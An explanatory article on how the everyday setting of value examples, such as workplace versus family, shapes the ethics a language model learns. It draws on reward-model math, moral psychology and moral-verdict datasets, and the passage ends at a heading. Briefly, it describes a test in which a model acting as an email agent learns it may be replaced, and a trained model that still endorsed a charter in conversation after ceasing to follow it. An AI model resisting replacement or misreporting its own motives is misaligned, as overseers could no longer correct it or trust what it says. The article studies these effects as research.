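# How the everyday setting of value examples shapes what a model learns as ethics

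## Why might the setting of an example change what a model learns?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across enormous collections of writing. Their developers then train them to answer questions usefully and behave decently, and much of this training consists of examples of better and worse conduct. A *value example* is one of these examples, such as a description of a conflict with a verdict on who was wrong, a pair of answers with the better one marked, or a reply that the developers want the model to imitate.

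The *setting* of a value example is the part of life it belongs to, such as medicine, family, work or politics. In one example, a nurse might find an error in a patient's chart. In others, two sisters might fall out over a funeral, or an employee might pad an expense claim. Nobody can write examples for every situation a model will meet, so developers rely on the model to apply what it learns to new situations. But a lesson about right and wrong learned from examples set in offices may not apply to family life.

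To test whether the setting matters, a researcher trains a model on one body of data (the *source*) and tests it on another (the *target*). *Transfer* is success in one setting that comes from training in another. *Out-of-distribution* is a looser term that means different in kind from the training data in any respect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) call their tests out-of-distribution because the training data were single-exchange conversations, while in the tests the model worked as a company's email agent, used tools, and discovered from the messages that it might be replaced. The format, length and stakes changed along with the setting, so we can learn little from the results about the effect of the setting alone.

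Other studies vary the moral theme, often using moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Haidt and Joseph put forward in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) explains that the theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (or purity). A foundation differs from a setting because the same foundation can come up in many settings, as loyalty does in families, armies and football clubs.

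### How examples train a model

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples may be judged scenarios, where the model reads a description of a conflict and has to produce the verdict that people gave, or conversations, where it has to produce the good reply that ends each one. In both cases, training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the desired text more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts this with training on preferences, which works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid.

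A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. The older way to use these pairs is to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a numerical score for the answer. Developers train it on the pairs until it tends to score the preferred answer higher. The main model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a newer way, which skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs.

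A model can be trained on a value with only a few thousand examples, which leave out most situations in life. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time. They used 4,000 preference pairs per value for direct preference training and, for fine-tuning, replies to prompts from a pool of 5,000 per value.

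*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why value training may fail. The training examples may cover too few contexts, or they may fit more than one motive, in which case the model can acquire the wrong one even in contexts that the data cover. The setting of the examples affects both. A dataset of only office disputes has no examples about families, and it is consistent with both a rule that applies only in offices and a rule that applies everywhere.

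### One example, three lessons

In an invented example, an employee finds out that a colleague is stealing from the company and reports it to the manager, and the label praises the employee. A model could learn any of the following from this example.

- A *principle*, which is a rule that holds everywhere: whoever discovers a theft should report it.
- A *local norm*, a rule tied to the setting: employees should report theft to their employer.
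- A *surface cue*, meaning wording that happens to go with the label. Perhaps "reported" and "manager" turn up mostly in examples that earn praise.

Suppose the thief is instead the narrator's brother, who has been taking money from their parents. A model that learned the principle will praise the narrator for reporting him. If the model learned the local norm, that norm doesn't apply because there is no employer, so the model has to rely on whatever else it has picked up about families, perhaps that one should speak to him first or keep quiet. A model that learned the surface cue responds to phrasing, so it will praise "I reported my brother" but may not praise "I told our mother what he had been doing", even though the conduct is much the same.

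All three lessons fit the original example and any further example about dishonest colleagues, so high accuracy on new workplace cases doesn't show which one the model learned. Replacing the colleague with the brother helps, but if the word "reported" stays in the text, the principle and the surface cue still lead to the same answer. A tester has to change the setting and the wording one at a time.

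Even then, the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model praises reporting the colleague and disapproves of reporting the brother. Many people might do the same. Across ten studies, *Punish or Protect?* found that people expect to protect someone close to them who steals. The model's pattern could come from two local norms, or equally from one broader principle, such as "weigh the harm of the theft against what you owe the thief", which gives different answers because the facts differ. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and non-basic otherwise. They suspect that many, perhaps most, of raters' comparisons are non-basic. If so, a label that praises reporting usually carries an unstated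 "in a case like this", and the model has to infer which cases are similar enough to count.

Li and colleagues built a dataset with this ambiguity. Their fine-tuning examples were chats in which the assistant expressed tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Those tastes could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only opinions about cheese. Before the fine-tuning, two copies of the same model had trained on different documents. One set explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other explained them by American values. After identical fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-America positions on political questions. The experiment varied the earlier documents and tested on new topics, so it doesn't test moral settings as such. It does show that what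 a model learns from the same example can depend on its earlier training.

The experiments of Baines and colleagues add a number to this. Their models had to pick a ship for a trading run in a fictional world, either by profit or by the clauses of a charter, and had first trained on documents describing one of those motives. When all 8,192 fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, the models stuck to the one from the documents: 90% of choices followed the charter in one model, 92% followed profit in the other. The researchers then replaced 164 examples, 2% of the total, with cases where the motives conflict and the answer favours the opposite one. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking from 92% to 46%. The setting was ship dispatch throughout and only the motive varied, so applying this to families and offices is an extrapolation. Still, it suggests that a few cases in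 which two lessons come apart can outweigh thousands in which they agree. (The model whose charter-following had collapsed went on endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model which lesson it has learned is apparently a poor way to find out.)

Reward models that predict an individual user's choices provide evidence that models rely on surface cues. These models receive a list of the user's earlier comparisons along with the new pair. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in that list, so that it described a person with the opposite tastes. The models kept their originally correct predictions in about 86% of cases. Yet they were using the list, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. They were therefore relying mostly on something in the list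 other than the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect shortcuts such as the topics of the user's earlier questions. The study concerned taste, not ethics, but a model that learns from office stories could go wrong in the same way, by relying on what the stories are about.

### What a mixed dataset teaches

So far the source has contained a single setting. Real datasets mix several, and a small calculation shows what the mixture can do. It needs the formula on which most reward models rest, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of two answers, then

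$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of zero means a 50% chance of preferring A, and a large positive gap means near certainty. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

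Now some invented numbers. Raters compare two answers to a person who has discovered a theft, "report it" and "say nothing". They prefer "report" in 90% of the workplace pairs and in 30% of the family pairs, and 80% of all pairs come from the workplace. Suppose also that the reward model ignores the setting and so has to assign one gap $\Delta$ to every pair. Over the whole dataset, the share of pairs in which raters prefer "report" is

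$$p = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

The average loss is $-p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, which is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, so training settles on $\Delta = \ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27$. The workplace pairs alone would have given $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and the family pairs alone $\ln(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$. Because the combined value is positive, this reward model scores "report" higher in every family case, although 70% of the family judgments go the other way.

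Adding some family examples does not fix this. If family examples make up a share $f$ of the total, the pooled preference is $0.9 - 0.6f$, which falls below one half only when $f$ exceeds two thirds.

| Family share of the pairs | Pooled preference for "report" | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 78% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 66.7% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 42% | −0.32 |
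| 100% | 30% | −0.85 |

Past that point the error moves to the other side, and the model recommends silence at work.

An overall score hides most of the damage. In the 80/20 mix, a reward model that always favours "report" agrees with the raters in 78% of pairs, while one that favoured "report" at work and silence at home would agree in 86%. That eight-point gap could be mistaken for ordinary disagreement among raters, but on the family pairs alone, the first model agrees with the raters 30% of the time and the second would agree 70% of the time.

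The same pooling affects direct preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces each reward with $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model under training gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ is a constant. (A further term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's.) A model that treated all the theft prompts alike would learn the same compromise in its own probabilities.

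*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general result behind this sum. It defines hidden context as anything that influences the raters but is not given to the reward model. With hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that here scores each answer by its average probability of beating the alternatives, pooled over everything hidden. For two answers, this gives the same ranking as the pooled percentage above. The paper's example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from wealthier families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, even to the students who need it. Pooling also differs from averaging the strength of preferences. In the theft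 example, the weighted average of the two gaps is 1.59, and it would change sign at a family share of about 72% instead of two thirds.

### When the model can read the setting

The calculation assumed a reward model that ignores the setting, but that assumption is often false. As Lambert explains, a reward model scores the prompt and the answer together, and here the prompt includes the word "brother." The model may therefore learn both norms, since nothing in the formula prevents it from learning a gap of 2.20 for colleagues and −0.85 for brothers.

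Training rewards a model for keeping the settings apart, but how much depends on the mix of examples. With 20% family pairs, keeping them apart lowers the average loss from 0.53 to 0.38. With 1% family pairs, it lowers the loss by only about 0.01, so training barely favors treating families separately. Whether a given model does separate them has to be tested.

Pitis and colleagues tested something close to it in 2024. They built more than 20,000 paired cases in which the better of two answers switches with the context. For instance, one prompt asks for an essay defending pineapple on pizza, and the better draft depends on whether the student is writing for a nutrition class or a business competition. Without the context, models could do no better than chance. With it, existing models picked the right answer in 63% to 81% of cases, and a reward model that the researchers fine-tuned on such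 reversals reached 96%. The existing models sometimes ignored the context. One reward model, explicitly told to rate bad answers higher, still favoured the ordinarily preferred answer 72% of the time. The results suggest that a model can learn opposite preferences for different contexts when the data present both clearly. However, the contexts here were a writer's purposes, with no moral conflict in them, and every reversal came with its counterpart, a balance that the 80/20 mix lacks.

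A model can also respond to details of the prompt that should not matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test that kept the answer identical and changed only a demographic detail in the prompt. The reward model scored the answer systematically higher when the prompt described a white or a male person. The same sensitivity that lets a model distinguish a brother from a colleague may also lead it to treat people differently because of their race or gender.

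Transfer is not always desirable, because a model can apply a lesson where it does not belong. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on user preferences, found a similar problem. In 71% to 92% of paired answers, the eight models applied a person's stated preference both where it fitted the situation and where it did not.

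## Do people judge the same act differently at home and at work?

People label value examples, so if they judge an act differently at home and at work, a model that does the same may have learned correctly. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) give a simple case in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*. Most people would think a mother badly at fault if she could easily feed her hungry child but didn't. They usually wouldn't think the same of a restaurant owner who didn't feed a hungry person who couldn't pay.

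Moral psychologists long had little evidence on such cases because they mostly asked people about strangers. Schein (2020), in *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments*, describes a gap between morality as people experience it and as researchers study it. In everyday life we know who did what to whom and can often guess why, but participants in experiments have judged runaway trolleys, strangers with odd sexual tastes, and abstract principles. Hester and Gray (2020), in *The Moral Psychology of Raceless, Genderless Strangers*, object that the characters in these scenarios have no identity. They argue that asking whether people condemn "shooting someone" is very different from asking whether liberals or conservatives condemn a white police officer who shoots a Black suspect. They still find bare scenarios useful because they highlight the structural parts of a moral act, such as intention,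 causation and harm.

Newer studies mostly vary the relationship between two people. This is close to varying the setting but not the same, since sisters can run a company together and a boss can have dinner at an employee's home.

### What people expect of a relationship

Earp and colleagues started from the idea that different relationships solve different recurring coordination problems. They used four functions of relationships, adapted from the psychologist Bugental.

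- *Care* means giving help and support without expecting a return.
- *Reciprocity* coordinates people of roughly equal status, power or claim on a resource.
- *Hierarchy* coordinates people whose status or power is unequal.
- *Mating* covers finding and keeping a sexual partner and, ultimately, having offspring who survive.

In the first study, 423 Americans, representative of the country in age, race and gender, imagined the best possible version of 20 kinds of relationship and rated how much each should serve each function, from −100 (definitely should not) to +100 (definitely should). Earp and colleagues call these expectations *relational norms*.

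| Relationship | Care | Reciprocity | Hierarchy | Mating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss and employee | 7.86 | 29.14 | 84.75 | −92.17 |
| Romantic partners | 92.43 | 84.95 | about −14 | 95.12 |
| Housemates | 24.90 | 87.30 | −4.48 | −52.39 |

The −14 follows from the romantic partners' average of 64.61 over the four functions. People disagreed a good deal in their individual ratings. Ratings of care between boss and employee had a standard deviation of 50, so many people think a good boss should look after the staff and many others think the opposite.

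The researchers then grouped the 20 relationships by the similarity of their profiles, and the groups did not separate home from work. One cluster, marked by unequal authority, included parents and their under-age children, bosses and employees, and teachers and students. Siblings, and parents with grown-up children, were part of a separate caring cluster. Customers and sellers were grouped with housemates and strangers. If these profiles govern moral judgment, "family" is too broad a label for a setting. A lesson from a story about a father and his ten-year-old might apply more easily to a boss and an employee than to a quarrel between two adult brothers.

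### From expectations to verdicts

For the second study, fifteen trained judges rated how much each of 86 everyday acts would weaken each function, leaving morality aside. The researchers kept twelve acts, three for each function. These included walking away from someone who is crying, repeatedly checking a phone while the other person tells a sad personal story, and refusing to follow a reasonable order. A new group of 1,320 Americans, who had heard nothing about functions, then rated how morally wrong each of the twelve acts would be, from 0 to 100, in one of ten relationships assigned at random. The study therefore compares different groups of people, and nobody judged the same act both at home and at work.

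The more the first group thought a relationship should serve a function, the worse the second group thought it was to neglect that function there. Earp and colleagues report that their model, which combined these relational norms with how unusual each act was and how narrowly it affected one function, accounted for 63% of the variance in average wrongness. Relational norms alone accounted for 30%, and unusualness alone for 8%. The comparison matters because people might disapprove of an act merely because it is rare in that relationship, in which case the effect would reflect surprise more than moral judgment.

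Earp and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. Perhaps people are just stricter about how we treat those close to us, or those we depend on, or our relatives. A third group, of 85 people, rated how close and how interdependent the partners in each relationship would be, and the researchers worked out genetic relatedness themselves. None of the three measures significantly predicted wrongness. The model with relational norms explained 69% of the variance in this analysis, and each rival explained 44%. (The three rivals score the same although none of their own predictors was significant, so the 44% presumably comes from other variables in the models, such as unusualness.)

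A further test asked whether relationships with similar norms also receive similar verdicts. To compare two relationships on one function, the researchers took the largest gap between the two distributions of ratings,

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of ratings at or below $x$. They averaged $D$ over the four functions, once for the expectations and once for the verdicts. Across the 45 possible pairs of the ten relationships, the two distances correlated at 0.43.

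The results for single functions are more mixed, and some of the figures first published were wrong. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, give correlations of 0.69 for mating, 0.50 for care, 0.29 for hierarchy and −0.10 for reciprocity. The hierarchy correlation had been 0.31 with a p-value of 0.041, and the corrected p-value is 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. So the evidence is solid for care but thin for hierarchy, the function that defines the relationship between boss and employee, and there is no sign of the effect for reciprocity. Earp and colleagues suspect that they had used "reciprocity" for both the tit-for-tat of business partners, who keep accounts, and the mutual attention to needs that people expect of friends.

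The correction also reversed one finding. People judged an act more harshly if it damaged several functions, whereas the original article had reported that they were harsher the more precisely it damaged a single one. Walking away from someone in tears, for instance, mainly weakens care, but the trained judges thought it weakened mating too.

In this study, the distributions of wrongness ratings looked fairly similar across relationships, though the researchers had deliberately chosen mild acts. The exception was acts such as refusing sex, which people rated closer to "not at all wrong" in every relationship except between romantic partners. The participants were all American. They judged only wrongness, so the study doesn't show whether praise shifts in the same way.

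### When the wrongdoer is your own parent or boss

Participants in those experiments were onlookers, but *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) put them in the victim's place. In one scenario, you do 80% of a job and your parents, superiors, colleagues or a salesperson give you only half the pay. In the first study, 454 Chinese participants rated the immorality of eight such scenarios from 1 to 7, each for one of the four relationships. The average immorality rating was 4.86 for parents, 5.06 for colleagues, 5.25 for superiors and 5.50 for salespeople. Only the difference between parents and salespeople was statistically significant.

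A second study, with 236 Chinese students, suggests that whether people judge a parent more leniently depends on the kind of violation. It covered 24 violations, sorted by moral foundation. Students rated unfairness more harshly when it came from a salesperson than from a parent (5.29 against 4.76), but they rated disloyalty more harshly when it came from a parent (5.36 against 4.83). People seem to forgive a parent for taking more than a fair share and to mind more when a parent fails to stand up for them. This fits the idea of relational norms better than the idea of general leniency towards family.

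The third study compared 301 Chinese and 273 American participants. The Chinese were stricter about superiors, colleagues and salespeople, while the Americans were stricter about parents. Ding and colleagues conclude that relationships influence Chinese judgments more than American ones. Their exact figures should be treated with some caution because they report the same confidence interval for different comparisons in the second and third studies. Even so, a model that learned family norms from American examples could well be wrong about families in China.

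Judgments also depend on how the question is worded. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, describes an experiment by Linke (2012) in which participants judged a theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how *bad* they rated the theft, but not how *morally wrong*. Malle suggests that "wrong" may capture the type of act, largely regardless of who commits it, whereas "bad" reflects the particular person and outcome and may be influenced by affection for people we love. Wrongness ratings did change in the study by Earp and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because Linke varied who committed the theft, while Earp and colleagues varied what the two people involved owed each other. Two datasets with the same stories could therefore differ in how much their labels depend on relationships,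 just because raters were asked what was bad in one and what was wrong in the other.

### The same people on two kinds of dilemma

A more direct test gives the same people a textbook dilemma and one from business. Much of this work set out to test Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops through six stages and that a person reasons at their current stage about every moral problem. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Scorers judge the reasons people give, whichever choice they make. At Stage 2 the reasons are about one's own needs and fair payback, at Stage 3 about the Golden Rule and being a good person, and at Stage 4 about keeping society in working order.

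Carpendale (1990), in *Selfish Incentive, Moral Choice, and Moral Justification*, gave 40 male students two dilemmas about Heinz and one about selling a used article. The article had cost $20 new, had broken down and might break down again. The seller could charge $20 by revealing no defects or $2 by revealing all of them. On a scale where 100 points make one stage, the students averaged 342 on the Heinz dilemmas and 241, a full stage lower, on the selling dilemma. No student scored higher on selling, and 29 of the 40 scored at least a stage lower.

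Part of that gap comes from the method. Every student had to argue both for and against disclosure, and there are few high-minded arguments for hiding a defect. The arguments for concealment, mostly that the seller has to survive or that the buyer had cheated first, averaged 204, while those for disclosure averaged 279. If we count only the arguments for disclosure, scores were 63 points lower than on the Heinz dilemmas instead of 101, still well over half a stage. The selling dilemma also set a moral norm against the student's own profit, while the Heinz dilemmas set one norm against another. The experiment therefore introduced business and self-interest together and can't separate their effects. Students also always got the selling dilemma first.

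Students who reasoned at a higher level than their peers about Heinz still tended to do so about selling, with a correlation of 0.55. Their reasoning shifted down together, so people may apply a different standard in the marketplace for what counts as a good enough reason. An earlier experiment that Carpendale describes supports this reading. It used two business dilemmas. For one, about selling a business, students gave Stage 2 reasons whatever the audience. For the other, they gave Stage 2 reasons to a business audience and higher-stage reasons to a philosophical audience.

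Most other studies found a difference in the same direction. *Managers' Moral Reasoning* (Weber, 1990) found that managers also reasoned at a lower stage about business dilemmas than about Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma. Carpendale counts eight earlier studies that used Kohlberg's revised scoring system to compare his dilemmas with others. Five found lower scores on the other dilemmas, and three found consistent scores.

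Moral judgment also varies between situations at work, as it does within the family. In *Homogeneity of Moral Judgement?*, Minnameier, Heinrichs and colleagues (1997) gave German insurance apprentices two dilemmas from their own trade. In one, a superior short of money asks an employee to forge a sales report. In the other, a widow claims on her late husband's life insurance, and the employee happens to know that he had concealed a serious illness. Of 52 apprentices, 36 relied mainly on different stages of moral reasoning in the two cases. Some of this variation must be noise, since a few answers can change a person's most frequent stage. Still, if judgment varies this much within one industry, we can learn little about offices and families in general from a difference between one office dilemma and one family dilemma.

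### Does conduct change too?

Half of Carpendale's students made their decision for real and kept the money from the sale. They hid fewer defects than the students who only imagined the sale, and charged $8.50 on average rather than $11.95. Carpendale had expected them to hide more. Both groups charged more than $4.55, the average price students called right. Carpendale's post hoc explanation is that real money made the buyer seem more real. The students' other answers fit this explanation. 78% expected to reveal more to an acquaintance than to a stranger, and still more, or everything, to a friend. The remaining nine said they would tell anyone everything.

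The best-known evidence that a work setting can change conduct comes from a study of bankers. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with up to $20 at stake on each toss. Beforehand, some answered questions about their job and the others about everyday matters such as leisure. The group asked about their job reported winning on 58.2% of tosses, compared with 51.6% in the other group, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Both groups had the same task and stakes, so the reminder of work probably caused the difference.

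*Heterogeneity in Banker Culture and Its Influence on Dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant increase in dishonesty. The first result may have been a fluke, or it may reflect the culture of one bank. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that banking has a single norm that every banker has absorbed.

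### Learning right and wrong case by case

In *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for why people's standards depend on context. They argue that calling something morally wrong is like any other act of sorting things into categories. They compare it to the category "things to pack into a suitcase", which people rarely use in daily life but frequent travellers can apply instantly because they have practised. Similarly, people learn that a certain act in certain circumstances is wrong, and each later encounter in which that matters strengthens the habit until the verdict becomes automatic.

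Context affects every step of a judgment because it determines which features of a case come to mind. In one experiment that McHugh and colleagues cite, people were quicker to confirm that a basketball floats after reading that someone used one when a boat sank than after reading that the ball was well worn. They already knew that basketballs float, but only the sentence about the boat made that fact relevant.

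On this account, an apparent principle is a generalisation from many rehearsed cases. Someone who keeps hearing that hitting people is wrong, and that kicking people is wrong, may form the category "causing harm to people" and later extend it to animals. McHugh and colleagues hold that such generalisations can look like rules without producing the judgment. A principle then differs from a local norm only in degree, depending on how many contexts a person has practised in.

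McHugh and colleagues also use the theory to predict how leniency spreads. They compare a colleague who has been taking office equipment home and padding expense claims with a close friend who has done the same to another employer. They expect people to be more lenient with the friend, and cite several studies in which people judged those close to them more gently. They then predict that someone who keeps excusing an act in friends will come to mind it less in anyone, but they give no data for this second prediction. The theory is also hard to refute, since almost any pattern of variation in judgment is compatible with some history of practice.

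### Harm to others

The strongest case that moral judgments stay the same across settings comes from research on children. The psychologist Elliot Turiel, in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983), distinguished a moral domain from a conventional one. Children typically say that calling a teacher by her first name would be fine in a school that allowed it, but that hitting another child would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it. Even preschool children draw this distinction.

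Turiel's interviews vary the rule or the authority behind it and keep the relationship between the children fixed. Earp and colleagues vary the relationship and keep the rule and authority fixed, and the acts they study are mild failures to help, obey or repay. The two can both be right, because people may believe everywhere that it is wrong to hurt someone for no good reason, yet apply different standards at home and at the office for who deserves help, deference or an even split. Judgments about harm also depend on the reason for it. In an example of Malle's, nobody thinks a father does wrong when he hurts his daughter by pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot.

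Why the judgment about hitting is so stable remains an open question. Turiel's explanation is that children understand that hitting hurts the victim, which is true in every school. McHugh and colleagues could reply that children hear "don't hit" at home, in class and in the playground, so they have practised the rule in all these settings. If understanding harm is enough, a model whose value examples all come from offices should apply what it learns to families too, but if stability comes from practice in many settings, office examples alone won't make the model's judgments stable.

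## Which parts of life do the training examples come from?

If a moral judgment becomes stable through practice in many settings, it matters which settings a model's value examples cover. Public datasets of moral verdicts focus heavily on family, friendship and romance. Public preference datasets come largely from questions people asked chatbots, and in the datasets researchers have audited, most of those people wanted information.

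### Datasets of moral verdicts

Five datasets of moral verdicts depend at least partly on "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict they were part of and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users reply with a verdict, blaming the author, the other person, everyone or no one.

The dataset *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) makes the most direct use of the forum. It contains 32,766 AITA posts from November 2018 to April 2019, along with 626,714 verdicts. Lourie and colleagues wanted real stories because they thought that published writing misrepresents the situations people face, and that crowd workers who invent stories leave patterns a model can exploit. In the 2,500 posts they set aside for development, 54.4% of verdicts blamed the other person and 29.8% blamed the post's author. *Scruples* keeps the full distribution of votes for each post,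 though half the posts have eight verdicts or fewer.

A second part of Scruples contains 10,000 pairs of actions taken from the posts' titles. For each pair, five crowd workers chose the less ethical action. Lourie and colleagues paired the actions at random, so the workers often had to compare acts from unrelated settings. One pair consisted of telling a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library and putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. All five workers thought the library remark was worse. To see what the actions were about, the researchers ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The groups were mainly about family, friends and partners, with some about retail and work.

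*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a larger and more varied dataset with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of them.

- *Justice* has about 27,000 examples. Workers wrote reasonable and unreasonable grounds for treating one person differently from another, and claims about what someone deserves.
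- *Virtue ethics* has almost 40,000 short scenes, each paired with a character trait that may or may not fit. Someone who keeps the extra change a shop assistant gave them by mistake is dishonest, for instance.
- *Deontology* has about 25,000 examples on duties. Some give a request and an excuse for refusing it, and others give a role and a supposed duty.
- *Utilitarianism* has about 23,000 pairs of situations, ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person in them.
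- *Commonsense morality* has about 21,000 first-person accounts. The model has to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way.

Some of the questions about roles depend explicitly on the setting. A high-school teacher should give her students feedback but has no duty to cook them dinner, while a parent usually has that duty to a child. In other examples, the workers chose the situations themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues sorted the examples by moral theory, not setting, so the labels don't show how many are about families and how many are about offices.

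The 11,000 longer accounts in the commonsense part of ETHICS come from AITA. They make up half of that part but only about 8% of all the examples in ETHICS. AITA's share of the words must be much higher, because these accounts can be six paragraphs long, while the other examples are a sentence or two.

For Social Chemistry 101, crowd workers read a one-line situation and wrote general rules that it brought to mind. Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, gathered 104,000 situations from four sources:

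- 32,000 titles of posts from r/confessions, a Reddit forum where people admit to things
- 30,000 titles of AITA posts, which they took from the Scruples data
- 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a collection of very short everyday stories
- 12,000 headlines from the American advice column Dear Abby.

About 71% of the situations come from people confessing or asking for advice. Forbes and colleagues left out the AITA users' verdicts and relied on the workers, who wrote 292,000 rules. Some situations involve work, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) cites a rule from the confessions against starting relationships in the workplace.

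The instructions for writing rules led workers to leave out much of the setting. They were to explain the basics of good behaviour as if to a five-year-old, and each rule had to make sense without the situation and apply beyond it. A rule about sharing macaroni cheese with your younger brother was too specific. In one example, the narrator punches a friend who stole from them. One rule written for it is that injuring a person is unacceptable, which mentions neither the friend nor the theft. Another is that betraying a friend is bad, which keeps the friendship but not the theft. The first rule is worded as a general principle, but the worker who wrote it may have been thinking only of quarrels between friends, and a model trained on the rule can't detect that.

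Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, used these rules as writing prompts. For each story, a worker chose one of three rules and wrote a realistic everyday situation, a person's goal, and two ways of reaching it, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it, each with a consequence. The researchers kept 12,000 of about 14,000 stories and ran a topic model on them too. It produced ten groups of words. They labelled three of these "relationships" and the other seven "education", "commerce", "domestic", "meals", "festive", "family" and "romantic".

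None of the labels is work, medicine or politics, though such stories do exist. The strongest word in the group labelled "family" is "work", so the topic model may have merged jobs with parenting. One published example is about a police interrogator who can question a suspect respectfully or have him waterboarded. In another, an employee in an open-plan office needs lunch, and the immoral choice is a strong-smelling curry. This is surely an office norm, since few people would object to curry at home.

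Moral Stories also contains a strong surface cue, because workers tended to give good actions happy outcomes. A classifier given both the action and its outcome labelled 98% to 99% of actions correctly, and Emelin and colleagues think it relied on whether the outcome was pleasant.

*DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 short actions from Social Chemistry and asked it to turn each into a dilemma with two options. GPT-4 could change the stakes a great deal, as when it turned "staying at a stable job" into a dilemma about an employee who discovers that a drug company is hiding its product's harmful side effects. The researchers generated more than 50,000 dilemmas, identified 17 topics and sampled 80 dilemmas from each, for a total of 1,360. Because of this equal sampling, workplace, school, religion and crime appear as often as family. The dataset doesn't mark either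 option as right, so it is more useful for studying what models choose than for teaching them what to choose.

Chiu and colleagues checked whether the dilemmas were realistic by comparing them with 30 AITA posts. For each post, they took the three most similar dilemmas and judged about half of these to be a real match.

| Dataset | Source of the situations | Settings | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
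| Scruples | AITA posts | Mostly family, friends and partners; some work and retail | AITA users; crowd workers for the pairs |
| ETHICS, long accounts | AITA posts | Those of AITA, without highly political or sexual posts | AITA users |
| ETHICS, all other parts | Crowd workers' own ideas | Various; labelled by moral theory, not by setting | Crowd workers |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Reddit titles, short stories, advice column | Mostly personal conflicts and everyday life | 137 crowd workers |
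| Moral Stories | Crowd workers, prompted by Social Chemistry rules | Relationships, home, school, shopping | The crowd workers who wrote the stories |
| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4, prompted by Social Chemistry actions | 17 topics in equal numbers | Nobody; no right answers |

These datasets are related despite their different formats. AITA titles from Scruples went into Social Chemistry, which supplied prompts for both Moral Stories and DailyDilemmas. Yejin Choi is an author of all four papers. A researcher who trains a model on Scruples and tests it on the long accounts in ETHICS is still using posts from the same forum. A good result would show that the model can handle a different selection of AITA posts, but would provide little evidence about whether it can judge a dispute in a hospital.

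### What people ask about on AITA

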